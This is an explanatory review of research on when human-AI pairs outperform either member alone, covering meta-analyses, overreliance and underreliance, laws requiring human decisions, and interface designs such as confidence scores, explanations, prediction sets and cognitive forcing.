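# When AI assistance complements human judgment and when it replaces it: the role of task design

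## What it means for AI to complement human judgment

Human–AI complementarity, sometimes called synergy, occurs when a person and an AI system together perform better than either does alone. Researchers study it in assisted judgment, such as when a radiologist reads a scan alongside a program's diagnosis, a judge weighs a risk score, or a programmer edits code that a model wrote. Researchers were comparing people with formulas before today's AI existed, and the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on clinical versus statistical prediction in 1954. More recent experiments also measure how the person and the machine perform together.

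A human-AI pair often fails to outperform both of its members, although many people assume it will. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, the pair did better than the person alone but worse than whichever member was better alone.

### Complementarity, augmentation and substitution

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, give a strict definition. Measure the error of the person, of the AI and of the pair on the same cases. Complementarity exists when

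error of the pair < the smaller of (error of the person, error of the AI).

AI complements human judgment when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, so matching the better of the two is not enough. Augmentation is a weaker result, in which the person does better with AI than without it, even if the AI alone would do better still. Substitution means that the AI's output determines the result. An organisation can arrange this openly by letting the software decide, but it can also happen when a person signs off on the output without judging the case.

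These terms are easiest to apply to decision tasks, in which people choose among given options. Creation tasks, such as writing text or code, have no short list of answers to mark right or wrong, so researchers need other measures of quality.

People can perform better with an AI than they do alone, yet still perform worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The 14-point gain over people alone shows augmentation, but the 4-point shortfall against the AI rules out complementarity. The researchers also set a bird-identification task, with the same interface and an AI of the same 73% accuracy. In that task, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%, better than either alone.

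A finding that people improved with AI therefore doesn't test complementarity without an AI-alone baseline, which measures how well the AI performs on the same cases without a person. Some studies can't have this baseline. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, gives the example of studies that measure how much people learn, where an improvement can establish only augmentation. The result also depends on how the human baseline is defined. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) put each question to several people. Individuals averaged 43.5%, while the majority answer was right 49.9% of the time, so a human-AI pair scoring 47% would beat the average individual but not the majority answer.

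### One hundred cases

Suppose that a person and an AI separately answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, with these results:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 55 | 15 |
| **Person wrong** | 20 | 10 |

The person scores 70 and the AI 75. A perfect chooser, who always sided with whichever of them was right, would score 90.

Assume that where the two agree, the shared answer stands. That settles 65 cases, 55 of them rightly and 10 wrongly, and leaves 35 disagreements. A correction is a case in which the AI is wrong and the person's involvement makes the final answer right. Let *c* be the number of corrections, out of a possible 15, and *d* the number of right AI answers, out of 20, that the person throws away. The pair then scores

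55 + *c* + (20 − *d*) = 75 + *c* − *d*.

The AI alone scores 75, so the pair beats it only if the person's corrections (*c*) outnumber the correct AI answers they reject (*d*). In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove the general version, which in effect requires a person who overrules the AI to be right more than half the time. Augmentation requires only that the pair beat the person's score of 70, which it does as long as *d* is less than *c* + 5.

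A team that makes 10 corrections and discards 6 right answers scores 79. That is complementarity, although the team collects only 4 of the 15 points that separate the AI from the perfect chooser. A team that makes 3 corrections and discards 4 right answers scores 74, which is better than the person and worse than the AI. A manager who measured only the unaided person would record a gain of four points and never learn that the AI alone would have gained five. (Tossing a coin over every disagreement would score 72.5 on average.)

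Campagner and colleagues counted the same quantities in data from clinical studies. In one study, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans, first unaided and then with the answer of a simulated AI. The radiologists alone were right 76% of the time, the AI alone 80% and the two together 77%. The radiologists corrected the AI 202 times and discarded its right answer 238 times. In another study, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays with a real AI system. The orthopaedists alone were right 79% of the time, the AI alone 78% and the two together 88%, with 45 corrections and 9 discards. The assumption about agreement is a simplification, because the orthopaedists sometimes changed their answer even when the AI agreed with them. They abandoned a shared right answer 16 times and moved from a shared wrong answer to the right one 10 times. This net loss of 6 was small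 compared with the net gain of 36 from the disagreements.

The share of items on which people could correct the AI can be much smaller than 15 in 100. Xu and colleagues compared over 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions involving knowledge, factuality, long documents and deception. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the items. A rule that chose between the human and AI answers by confidence scored 69.3%, only slightly more than the 68.9% the AI scored alone, partly because the model's confidence was about the same whether its answers were right or wrong.

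### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, as when a driver follows a navigation app past a "road closed" sign, and automation bias is the tendency to do this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that dermatologists' accuracy fell when they saw an AI's wrong answer, and notes that under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, human overseers should remain aware of automation bias.

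Underreliance means rejecting or discounting the AI's answer when it is right. For example, someone sees a clear sky, ignores a forecast of rain and comes home wet. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes an experiment in which people tried to tell lies from truths with the help of a model that was right about 90% of the time. They scored 76%, about 13 points lower than if they had copied the model every time.

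Correcting one of these errors can worsen the other. In the 100-case example, the weaker team rejected fewer of the AI's right answers than the stronger team did, 4 against 6, but it relied too much on the AI when the AI was wrong. In the 15 cases where the AI was wrong and the person had been right unaided, the weaker team accepted the AI's answer 12 times and the stronger team 5 times. Training the weaker team to trust the AI more would raise its score to at most 75, the AI's score on its own.

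### Where the room for improvement comes from

The possible gain from combining human and AI judgment depends on how differently the two judge, and how people rely on the AI determines how much of that gain they get. Hemmer and colleagues trace differences in judgment to two sources. The human or the AI may have information that the other lacks, or both may have the same information but differ in what they can do with it.

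Contextual information means relevant facts that the person has and the AI does not. In Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but a friend who knows that he has just broken his leg will predict better.

Hemmer and colleagues tested the effect with house prices. Participants estimated the prices of 15 houses, saw an AI's estimates and then gave final figures. The AI used each house's address, number of rooms and floor area. Participants who had only the same data missed the price by an average of $251,282 unaided and $160,095 with the AI. The AI greatly improved their estimates, but they did not do significantly better than the AI alone, which missed by $163,080. Other participants also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI never received. Their average error was $200,510 unaided and $148,009 with the AI, significantly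 lower than the AI's own error.

Hemmer and colleagues distinguish the potential for complementarity from the effect that a pair achieves, and the photograph increased both. Part of the potential, which they call inherent, comes from picking the better of two existing answers. The rest, which they call collaborative, comes from cases where neither party is right alone but exchanging information could lead them to the answer. In the 100-case example, the inherent potential is the 15 cases that only the person gets right, and the collaborative potential is the 10 that neither gets right, which the assumption about agreement counts as errors. The photograph increased the inherent potential, and participants captured 45% of it, compared with 34% without the photograph.

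To study differences in capability, the same researchers had people and AI classify distorted images. They trained one model in the ordinary way and another, the complementary model, to do well on images that people find hard. On 15 test images chosen so that the two models would tie, both models erred on 27% and people alone on about 30%. People working with the ordinary model erred on 25%, and people working with the complementary model erred on 15%. On the wider test set, the complementary model erred on 34% of images and the ordinary model on 27%. The experiment therefore supports choosing a model whose errors differ from people's when the alternative is equally accurate. It doesn't show how much accuracy is worth giving up for that difference.

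Correlated errors, where the person and the AI tend to be wrong on the same cases, reduce what the two can gain by working together. A shopper might read a shop's opening hours on an outdated web page, ask an AI assistant that draws on the same page, and take the matching answer as confirmation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns of the same problem when researchers and AI systems rely on the same literature. Suppose the person is still right on 70 cases and the AI on 75, but both are right on 68, only the person on 2, only the AI on 7 and neither on 23. The perfect chooser now scores 77 instead of 90. In the formal model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), more overlap similarly narrows the range of AI ability in which complementarity is possible. Assistance can itself create the overlap. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports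 that people's errors resembled the model's more closely when they had its help.

### What accuracy leaves out

A count of right answers leaves out the time and other resources used to get them. If the person in the 100-case example spends six minutes on each case, the stronger team uses ten hours to get four more right answers than the AI would have got alone, or two and a half hours for each. That much time may be justified in cancer screening and excessive in sorting hotel reviews. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, propose subtracting the resources used from the gain, at an exchange rate that each institution must state and defend.

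The count also doesn't show whom the errors affect. The team's 10 corrections could all benefit one group of patients while its 6 discards all harm another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which a score did not make people's decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them. Accountability also matters, because a patient or a defendant may need someone who can give reasons and take responsibility for a mistake.

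Ferrario and colleagues conclude that complementarity is evidence of a reliable process rather than a goal in itself. When a patient receives a diagnosis from a doctor working with an AI, nobody can compute a complementarity score for that diagnosis, because that requires knowing the correct diagnosis. But the patient can have grounds to trust the procedure, namely a record of doing better than either the doctor or the AI alone, evidence that it meets medical standards, and a clinic that audits its errors. The record of complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. Deferring to a flawless AI would be reliable even though no doctor working with it could improve on its results, and a doctor and an AI can do better together than either does alone and still perform poorly. Ferrario and colleagues therefore advise regulators against making complementarity a compliance target.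 Their account also makes evidence of reliability harder to maintain, because a record applies only to one version of the AI in one procedure, and an update can immediately weaken that evidence.

### When the law requires a person to decide

Some laws forbid AI from replacing human judgment in certain decisions. *California SB 1120* (AGORA, 2024) bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying health care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that determination. Another California bill, AB 1979, became law on September 30, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). The July version of the bill required health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians can still exercise independent professional judgment when software informs care (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, 2026). *Recital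 61* of the EU AI Act accepts AI as a support for judges but reserves the final decision for humans.

Where such rules apply, nobody may use the AI alone, so augmentation is the right standard for deciding whether to use it. The team that scores 74 is worth having because the lawful alternative scores 70. Measuring the AI-alone baseline is still useful because it shows how much accuracy the rule sacrifices (here one right answer in 100), which legislators can weigh against accountability. But a legal duty to decide does not guarantee that a person exercises judgment. A reviewer can sign every output without reading it, in which case the AI has replaced the reviewer's judgment despite the legal safeguard.

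### Four views on design

Researchers disagree about how to raise a team's score from 74 to 79. Some would show people more about the AI's answer, such as its confidence and the reasons for it. Others would have people commit to their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. A third group prefers routing, a rule that sends each case, or each part of a task, to the person, the AI or both. A fourth would let the AI decide alone where it is the better judge.

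## What pooled experiments show about people and AI working together

A single experiment can show that a design worked for one group of people on one task. Researchers use meta-analysis, which statistically combines results from many experiments, to find out how often people and AI do better together. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is the main one that compares the person alone, the AI alone and the two together in every experiment it covers.

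### How the 2024 study combined the experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases of research papers for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. A paper qualified only if it reported how well the person, the AI and the pair each performed, with enough statistics to compare them. The search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments, which produced 370 separate results because many of them tried several designs or measured performance in several ways.

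The experiments measured different things, such as diagnostic accuracy, errors in pricing houses and the quality of written summaries, so the researchers converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, with a small correction for experiments with few participants. By convention, a *g* of about 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means that the human-AI pair scored about 2.3 points lower on average than the comparison group.

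### The main results

On average, the human–AI pairs did better than the person alone (*g* = +0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). Pairs therefore commonly showed augmentation, but not complementarity, which requires beating both members. They also beat the weaker member by a wide margin (*g* = +1.14), so their performance usually fell between the two.

The table shows how the results varied with the task and the design. Some of its figures come from the preprint, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* The 95% interval is a range of averages that fit the data reasonably well. When it includes zero, the data are consistent with either a gain or a loss.

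| Experiments | Results | Pair against the better of the two (95% interval) | Pair against the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | +0.64 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) | +0.40 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | +0.74 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | +0.52 |
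| AI explained its answer | 142 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | +0.62 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | +0.65 |
| AI's confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) | +0.59 |
| Confidence not shown | 269 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) | +0.66 |

### Who was better alone

The largest difference in the table is between experiments where the person was better alone and those where the AI was. The pair outperformed both members when the person was better, but did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, even though people gained more from the AI's help in those experiments than in the others.

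Part of this difference arises because the pair had to beat its stronger member. When the person is stronger, complementarity requires only that advice from the weaker AI help the person a little. When the AI is stronger, a person who starts far behind must catch up with it and also correct some of its errors. But this can't explain all of the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that if a pair's performance were simply the average of its members', no pair could beat the better one. The successful pairs must have been choosing between the two answers with some skill.

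Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from Cabrera and colleagues, one involving hotel reviews and the other birds. The AI was equally accurate on both, but people and AI together did better than either alone only on the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. This skill would matter in more than 95% of the human-AI systems they studied, because the person made the final decision.

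A rough calculation fits their suggestion. It assumes that every case has two possible answers, that the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, and that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. In the hotel task, people alone scored 55% and the AI scored 73%, so they would disagree on about 48 of every 100 reviews. To score 69% with the AI, as they did, participants would have to choose the right answer in about 60% of those disagreements. Always following the AI would have been right in 69% of them. In the bird task, people alone scored 81%, and they would disagree with the AI in about 36 of every 100 cases. To score 90% with the AI, as they did, they would have to choose the right answer in about 86% of those disagreements, whereas always keeping their own answer would have been right in only 61%.

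The calculation depends on those assumptions, and two tasks can't establish a general rule. The tasks also differ in more than how skilled people are at them. For instance, a bird's markings are visible in the picture, while someone writing a fake review tries to make it look real. People may therefore find the AI's mistakes about birds easier to spot, however good they are at the task overall.

### Decision tasks and creation tasks

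Combining people and AI led to losses in decision tasks and an apparent gain in creation tasks. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain itself was not, because it rested on only 34 results. MIT Sloan's press release *Humans and AI* (2024) overstated the evidence when it described creative collaborations as often better than the best of humans or AI.

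Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks suit human-AI pairs because these tasks mix two kinds of work. Someone designing an image has to think of what it should show, which people may do better, and then fill in routine detail, which an AI can do at least as well. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then picked the final answer.

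Creation tasks may have gone better simply because the AI of 2020 to 2023 was worse at writing and drawing than the participants were. In the preprint's figures for these tasks, the pairs beat the AI alone by 1.07 and the person alone by only 0.52, which implies that the person was usually the stronger member. In decision tasks, the pairs beat the AI by 0.22 and the person by 0.65, so the AI was usually stronger. If the AI's weakness at creation tasks explains the difference, the advantage would shrink as the AI improved.

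### Explanations, confidence and divided work

Much of the research on AI-assisted decisions tries to improve those decisions by showing people why the AI gave an answer or how confident it is. On average, neither made a significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by about as much with explanations (−0.25) as without them (−0.21). Pairs did somewhat better when people saw the AI's confidence, but chance could account for that. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to pay less attention to these features and more to how people and AI divide the work.

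The study had little evidence about dividing the work, however. Only 3 of the 106 experiments assigned parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on its analysis of each patient, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, a model classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person and left the rest to people. This raised accuracy to 84%, from 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves. The average gain across the three experiments was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the results are also consistent with a substantial loss.

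Explanations could also help under some conditions even if their average effect is near zero. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers to see whether participants had a chance to learn. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers had been right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions that gave participants this feedback.

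This feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained itself. Pairs given explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.31). Pairs given both tended to do better (+0.30), although the interval included zero. This is plausible because people who never see the right answer can't learn which explanations accompany mistakes. But the figure for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 results, and no study compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation they found could reflect other differences between the studies.

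### How far the averages apply

The same caution applies to every comparison in the 2024 table. Nobody randomly assigned strong AIs, creation tasks or explanations to experiments, so a feature that seems to improve results may be more common in experiments that would have gone well without it.

Results also varied widely across the experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in the results for complementarity reflects real differences between the experiments, and the rest reflects chance in who took part. Of the 315 accuracy results from decision tasks, 140 (44%) showed the pair beating the better of the person or the AI working alone. Some of those gains were probably luck, but the average loss is still a poor guide to how a particular pair will do.

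The results also varied by year of publication. Compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone, the pairs' average effect was −0.56 in 2020, −0.47 in 2021, +0.01 in 2022 and +0.11 in the first half of 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect in either direction. People's gains from AI help hardly changed between 2020 and 2022, but the pairs' average effect compared with the AI alone rose from −0.21 to +0.82. The later experiments therefore seem to have used AI that was weaker relative to the participants, which made the better of the two easier to beat. This makes the improvement weak evidence that researchers were learning to design better collaborations.

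Researchers may also have chosen tasks that don't resemble ordinary work. Many participants were online workers hired for the experiment, and some experiments measured accuracy on as few as 15 images. In 65 of the 370 results, the experimenters simulated the AI's answers. Many other results came from simple statistical models. Compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, pairs did much worse with these models (−0.59) than with deep learning (−0.02). In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) therefore interpret the averages as describing older research, which may not apply to people working with current models.

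Average performance can also fail to reflect why a person is involved. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the 2024 study, a referee argued that hospitals and courts keep people involved for fear of rare, serious errors. Even a 0.1% error rate can cripple a software system, and a person who catches such errors may be worth having even if the average score falls. Vaccaro and colleagues agree that average accuracy leaves this out, and they propose measures that give serious errors more weight. Their data can't show whether people catch those errors.

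Selective publication is a smaller concern for the main finding. The researchers found no sign of it when they compared the person and AI together with the better of the two alone, and removing any single experiment or paper left that average between −0.28 and −0.19. They did find signs of it in the comparison with the person alone, so the gain of 0.64 may be too high.

### Results with generative AI

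Schemmer's 2023 doctoral thesis, *From Competition to Complementarity*, which includes a meta-analysis that predates the 2024 study, also found that people working with AI can outperform people alone but often don't outperform the AI alone.

The same pattern appears with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in their first study. Pairs again did better than the person alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). This loss looks larger than the −0.23 in the 2024 study, but the intervals overlap, and the loss was −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The new study is therefore not good evidence that collaboration has become worse. It does suggest that the improvement between 2020 and 2023 was not the start of a lasting trend.

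Only 54 of the 451 experiments in *AutoAnalysis* measured the AI alone, so the evidence on complementarity comes from a small share of the total. The study covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so most of the experiments probably used older models than those available in late 2026. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, as did an agent built on a different company's model. That agent agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no errors in the extracted averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues still call for larger, independent checks.

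A 2024 study offered the hopeful finding that when the person was stronger than the AI, the two together outperformed either one alone. The newer results weaken that finding. Pairs outperformed the person alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was.

Evidence from medicine is sparser. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models. Two of them suggested a gain of about 5 percentage points in scores for diagnosis and treatment decisions. But the predicted effect in a new setting ranges from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, so the average is almost no help in predicting the effect at a given hospital. In the studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians using it did not always outperform it.

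*AutoAnalysis* offers more support than the 2024 study for two of the proposed designs. Pairs that divided the work did better relative to both the person alone and whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Pairs in which the AI explained its answers did better relative to the person alone, but the researchers mention no such advantage relative to the better of the two. They tested many features without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of these links may be due to chance. They call for controlled experiments to find out which designs cause the improvement.

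## The case for showing people more about the AI's answer

A right answer from an AI usually looks the same on the screen as a wrong one. Many designers conclude that people use AI badly because they can't see when it is reliable, and that the interface should show them. In the 100-case example, the person and the AI disagree 35 times, and the AI is right in 20 of those cases. A person who can't tell which 20 can do no better than accept every AI answer, which scores 75. Suppose the screen now marks some answers as doubtful, including 12 of the AI's 15 wrong answers in these disagreements but only 5 of its 20 right ones. Overruling the AI whenever the mark appears would raise the score to 75 + 12 − 5 = 82. This improvement requires no extra skill from the person or the AI, and the person still decides every case.

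Designers have tried to provide such a signal by displaying the AI's confidence, explaining its answer, listing several candidate answers, or linking the answer to evidence that people can check. They can also make people stop and think before the answer appears, so that people use the information they have.

### Explanations and confidence

A confidence score is easiest to use when it is calibrated, which means, for example, that about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence are right. Many neural networks produce badly calibrated scores, but developers can adjust the scores using cases with known answers. An explanation helps less directly, by giving the AI's reasons so that people can reject an answer that rests on a bad one. A program that classifies reviews as positive or negative might highlight the words that most influenced its output, while a language model can write out its reasons,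 which researchers call a rationale.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested both methods. In earlier studies that credited explanations with improving people's decisions, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have looked like an improvement. Bansal and colleagues instead chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. Everyone learned the right answer after each case.

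On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, better than either alone. This result, called complementarity, also occurred on the other two tasks. People who also saw an explanation scored 88% on beer reviews, and explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. Poor explanations were probably not the reason, because explanations a researcher wrote by hand did not significantly improve accuracy either.

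The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception, since explanations there improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found those reviews easy, noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

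The researchers also tried explanations that changed with the AI's confidence. When its confidence was low, the screen showed the case for the second most likely answer as well. People then agreed less often with the AI's low-confidence answers, but this helps only if they can then find the right answer, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

Confidence did better than explanations in this experiment, but everyone who saw the AI's answer also saw its confidence, so the results can't show how much the confidence score contributed. Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment where people sensibly accepted high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice, yet made no better decisions. They struggled with the same cases as the AI, so they couldn't improve on its answers when it was unsure.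 The same review reports that hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. In the question-answering experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers, and the quality of its explanation mattered more.

People may also misread an accurate probability. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that decisions improved when researchers calibrated the confidence scores and then adjusted them for the way people perceive probabilities. But changing how scores are displayed can't help if they don't separate right answers from wrong ones, as with the GPT-5-mini scores that Xu and colleagues examined.

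### Short lists of candidate answers

When an AI gives a single answer, people can't see how close the alternatives were. A prediction set lists every plausible answer, so a long list indicates that the model is uncertain. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the length of each list so that the lists contain the right answer at a chosen rate.

For a rate of 90%, the simplest version works as follows. Developers set aside, say, 99 cases with known answers. For each case, they subtract the score that the model gave the right answer from 1, so a large result means that the model did badly. They sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest, which might be 0.85. For a new case, the list then includes every answer with a score of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. If one answer scores 0.92, it stands alone. If the top scores are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.18 and the rest are below 0.15, the list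 has three entries. If α is the share of misses that the developers will tolerate, the method guarantees that

probability that the list contains the right answer ≥ 1 − α,

provided that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The guarantee covers the average case, so lists for the hardest cases may miss more often.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people online, who identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in Reddit comments, or types of proper names in sentences. Some had no help, some always saw the model's top three answers, and others saw lists of its answers that varied in length. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but people did better with the varying lists on all three tasks. On emotions, they scored 59.1% with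 varying lists and 55.4% with three answers.

However, the model's first choice alone was right on 67.2% of the emotions, and it also beat the assisted participants on proper names. People with varying lists outperformed both the model and unaided people only on photographs, where unaided people were already better than the model. Lists helped most when they had a single entry. Longer lists tended to appear on cases that people also found hard, which again limited what people could add.

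The benefit may also depend on how closely the cases resemble the model's training data. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang and Kamali, 2024) reports a large online experiment in which prediction sets did no better than ordinary displays of the top answers on easy images, and sometimes did worse. They had some advantage on images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points to a more basic difficulty, that a list alone doesn't determine how best to use it. A doctor who sees only a list of three diagnoses doesn't know whether the first is slightly or vastly more likely than the third, and so can't tell how much contrary evidence should outweigh it.

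Some researchers avoid this difficulty by taking away the option to ignore the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, had 2,751 people label images using prediction sets. People who had to choose from the set were more accurate than people who could go outside it. But when the set omits the right answer, the restriction forces an error on anyone who would have been right alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, showed how to limit how often this harm occurs, but found that doing so trades off against accuracy.

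The same approach produced complementarity in a computer game about fighting wildfires. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) ran a study of 1,600 people in which an AI narrowed the moves open to players. Players with narrowed choices did about 30% better than unaided players and over 2% better than the AI alone. These results only partly support the case for showing people more, since the design also limits what people can do with the information.

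### Making people stop and think

People may ignore explanations and confidence scores because reading them takes effort. Cognitive forcing interrupts a quick decision so that the person thinks about the case. Doctors already do this without AI, through checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested forcing designs with 199 crowdworkers and a simulated AI. Participants saw pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. The AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of them added a confidence score when the AI was unsure. Three forcing designs made people click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then revise it. The table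 shows how well people identified the ingredient.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than if they had never seen its suggestion. Forcing also did not significantly improve accuracy across all the meals. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, so they corrected more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its good advice. With either kind of design, people were far less accurate than the AI alone, which scored 75%.

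Users also rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for the ordinary designs. They trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but chance could explain those differences. Across the experiment, participants who rated their system higher for trust and preference tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose the interface its users liked best might therefore let more errors through.

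The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who got both the ingredient and the substitute right from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort. Among other people, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so this experiment does not show that having people decide first, the design at the centre of the next view, works better than the other two.

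### When checking costs less than redoing the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest that explanations often fail because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If following an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people have little reason to follow it, and many will accept the answer without checking it.

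Suppose an analyst asks an AI for the notice period in a long contract, and the AI is wrong one time in ten. The analyst needs 20 minutes to find the answer unaided, and a mistake takes 150 minutes to repair. Accepting every answer therefore leads to an average of 15 minutes of repairs per contract, which is less than the 20 minutes needed to find the answer unaided.

Now suppose that the AI adds a written rationale, and that checking it takes 18 minutes because the analyst has to reread most of the contract. One time in ten, the analyst finds an error and spends another 20 minutes finding the right answer, which adds 2 minutes on average. The total is 20 minutes, so the rationale saves no time. If the AI instead links to the relevant clause and the check takes 3 minutes, the total falls to 5 minutes. The table shows the average minutes per contract for errors of different severity, assuming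 that a check catches every mistake and that the analyst's own work is always right.

| | Error costs 30 minutes | Error costs 150 minutes | Error costs 600 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 3 | 15 | 60 |
| Redo every task | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Check the rationale (18 minutes) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Check the linked clause (3 minutes) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When errors waste little time, accepting every answer is best, even if the AI provides a link. When they waste a lot, the analyst should check the answer or redo the task, and the only quick option is to check using the link. In general, let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *V* the time to check, *R* the time to redo the task and *L* the time lost by accepting a wrong answer. Checking beats redoing when *V* < (1 − *p*)*R*, and it beats accepting when *V* < *p*(*L* − *R*). If accepting a wrong answer loses the analyst 150 minutes,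 these limits are 18 and 13 minutes.

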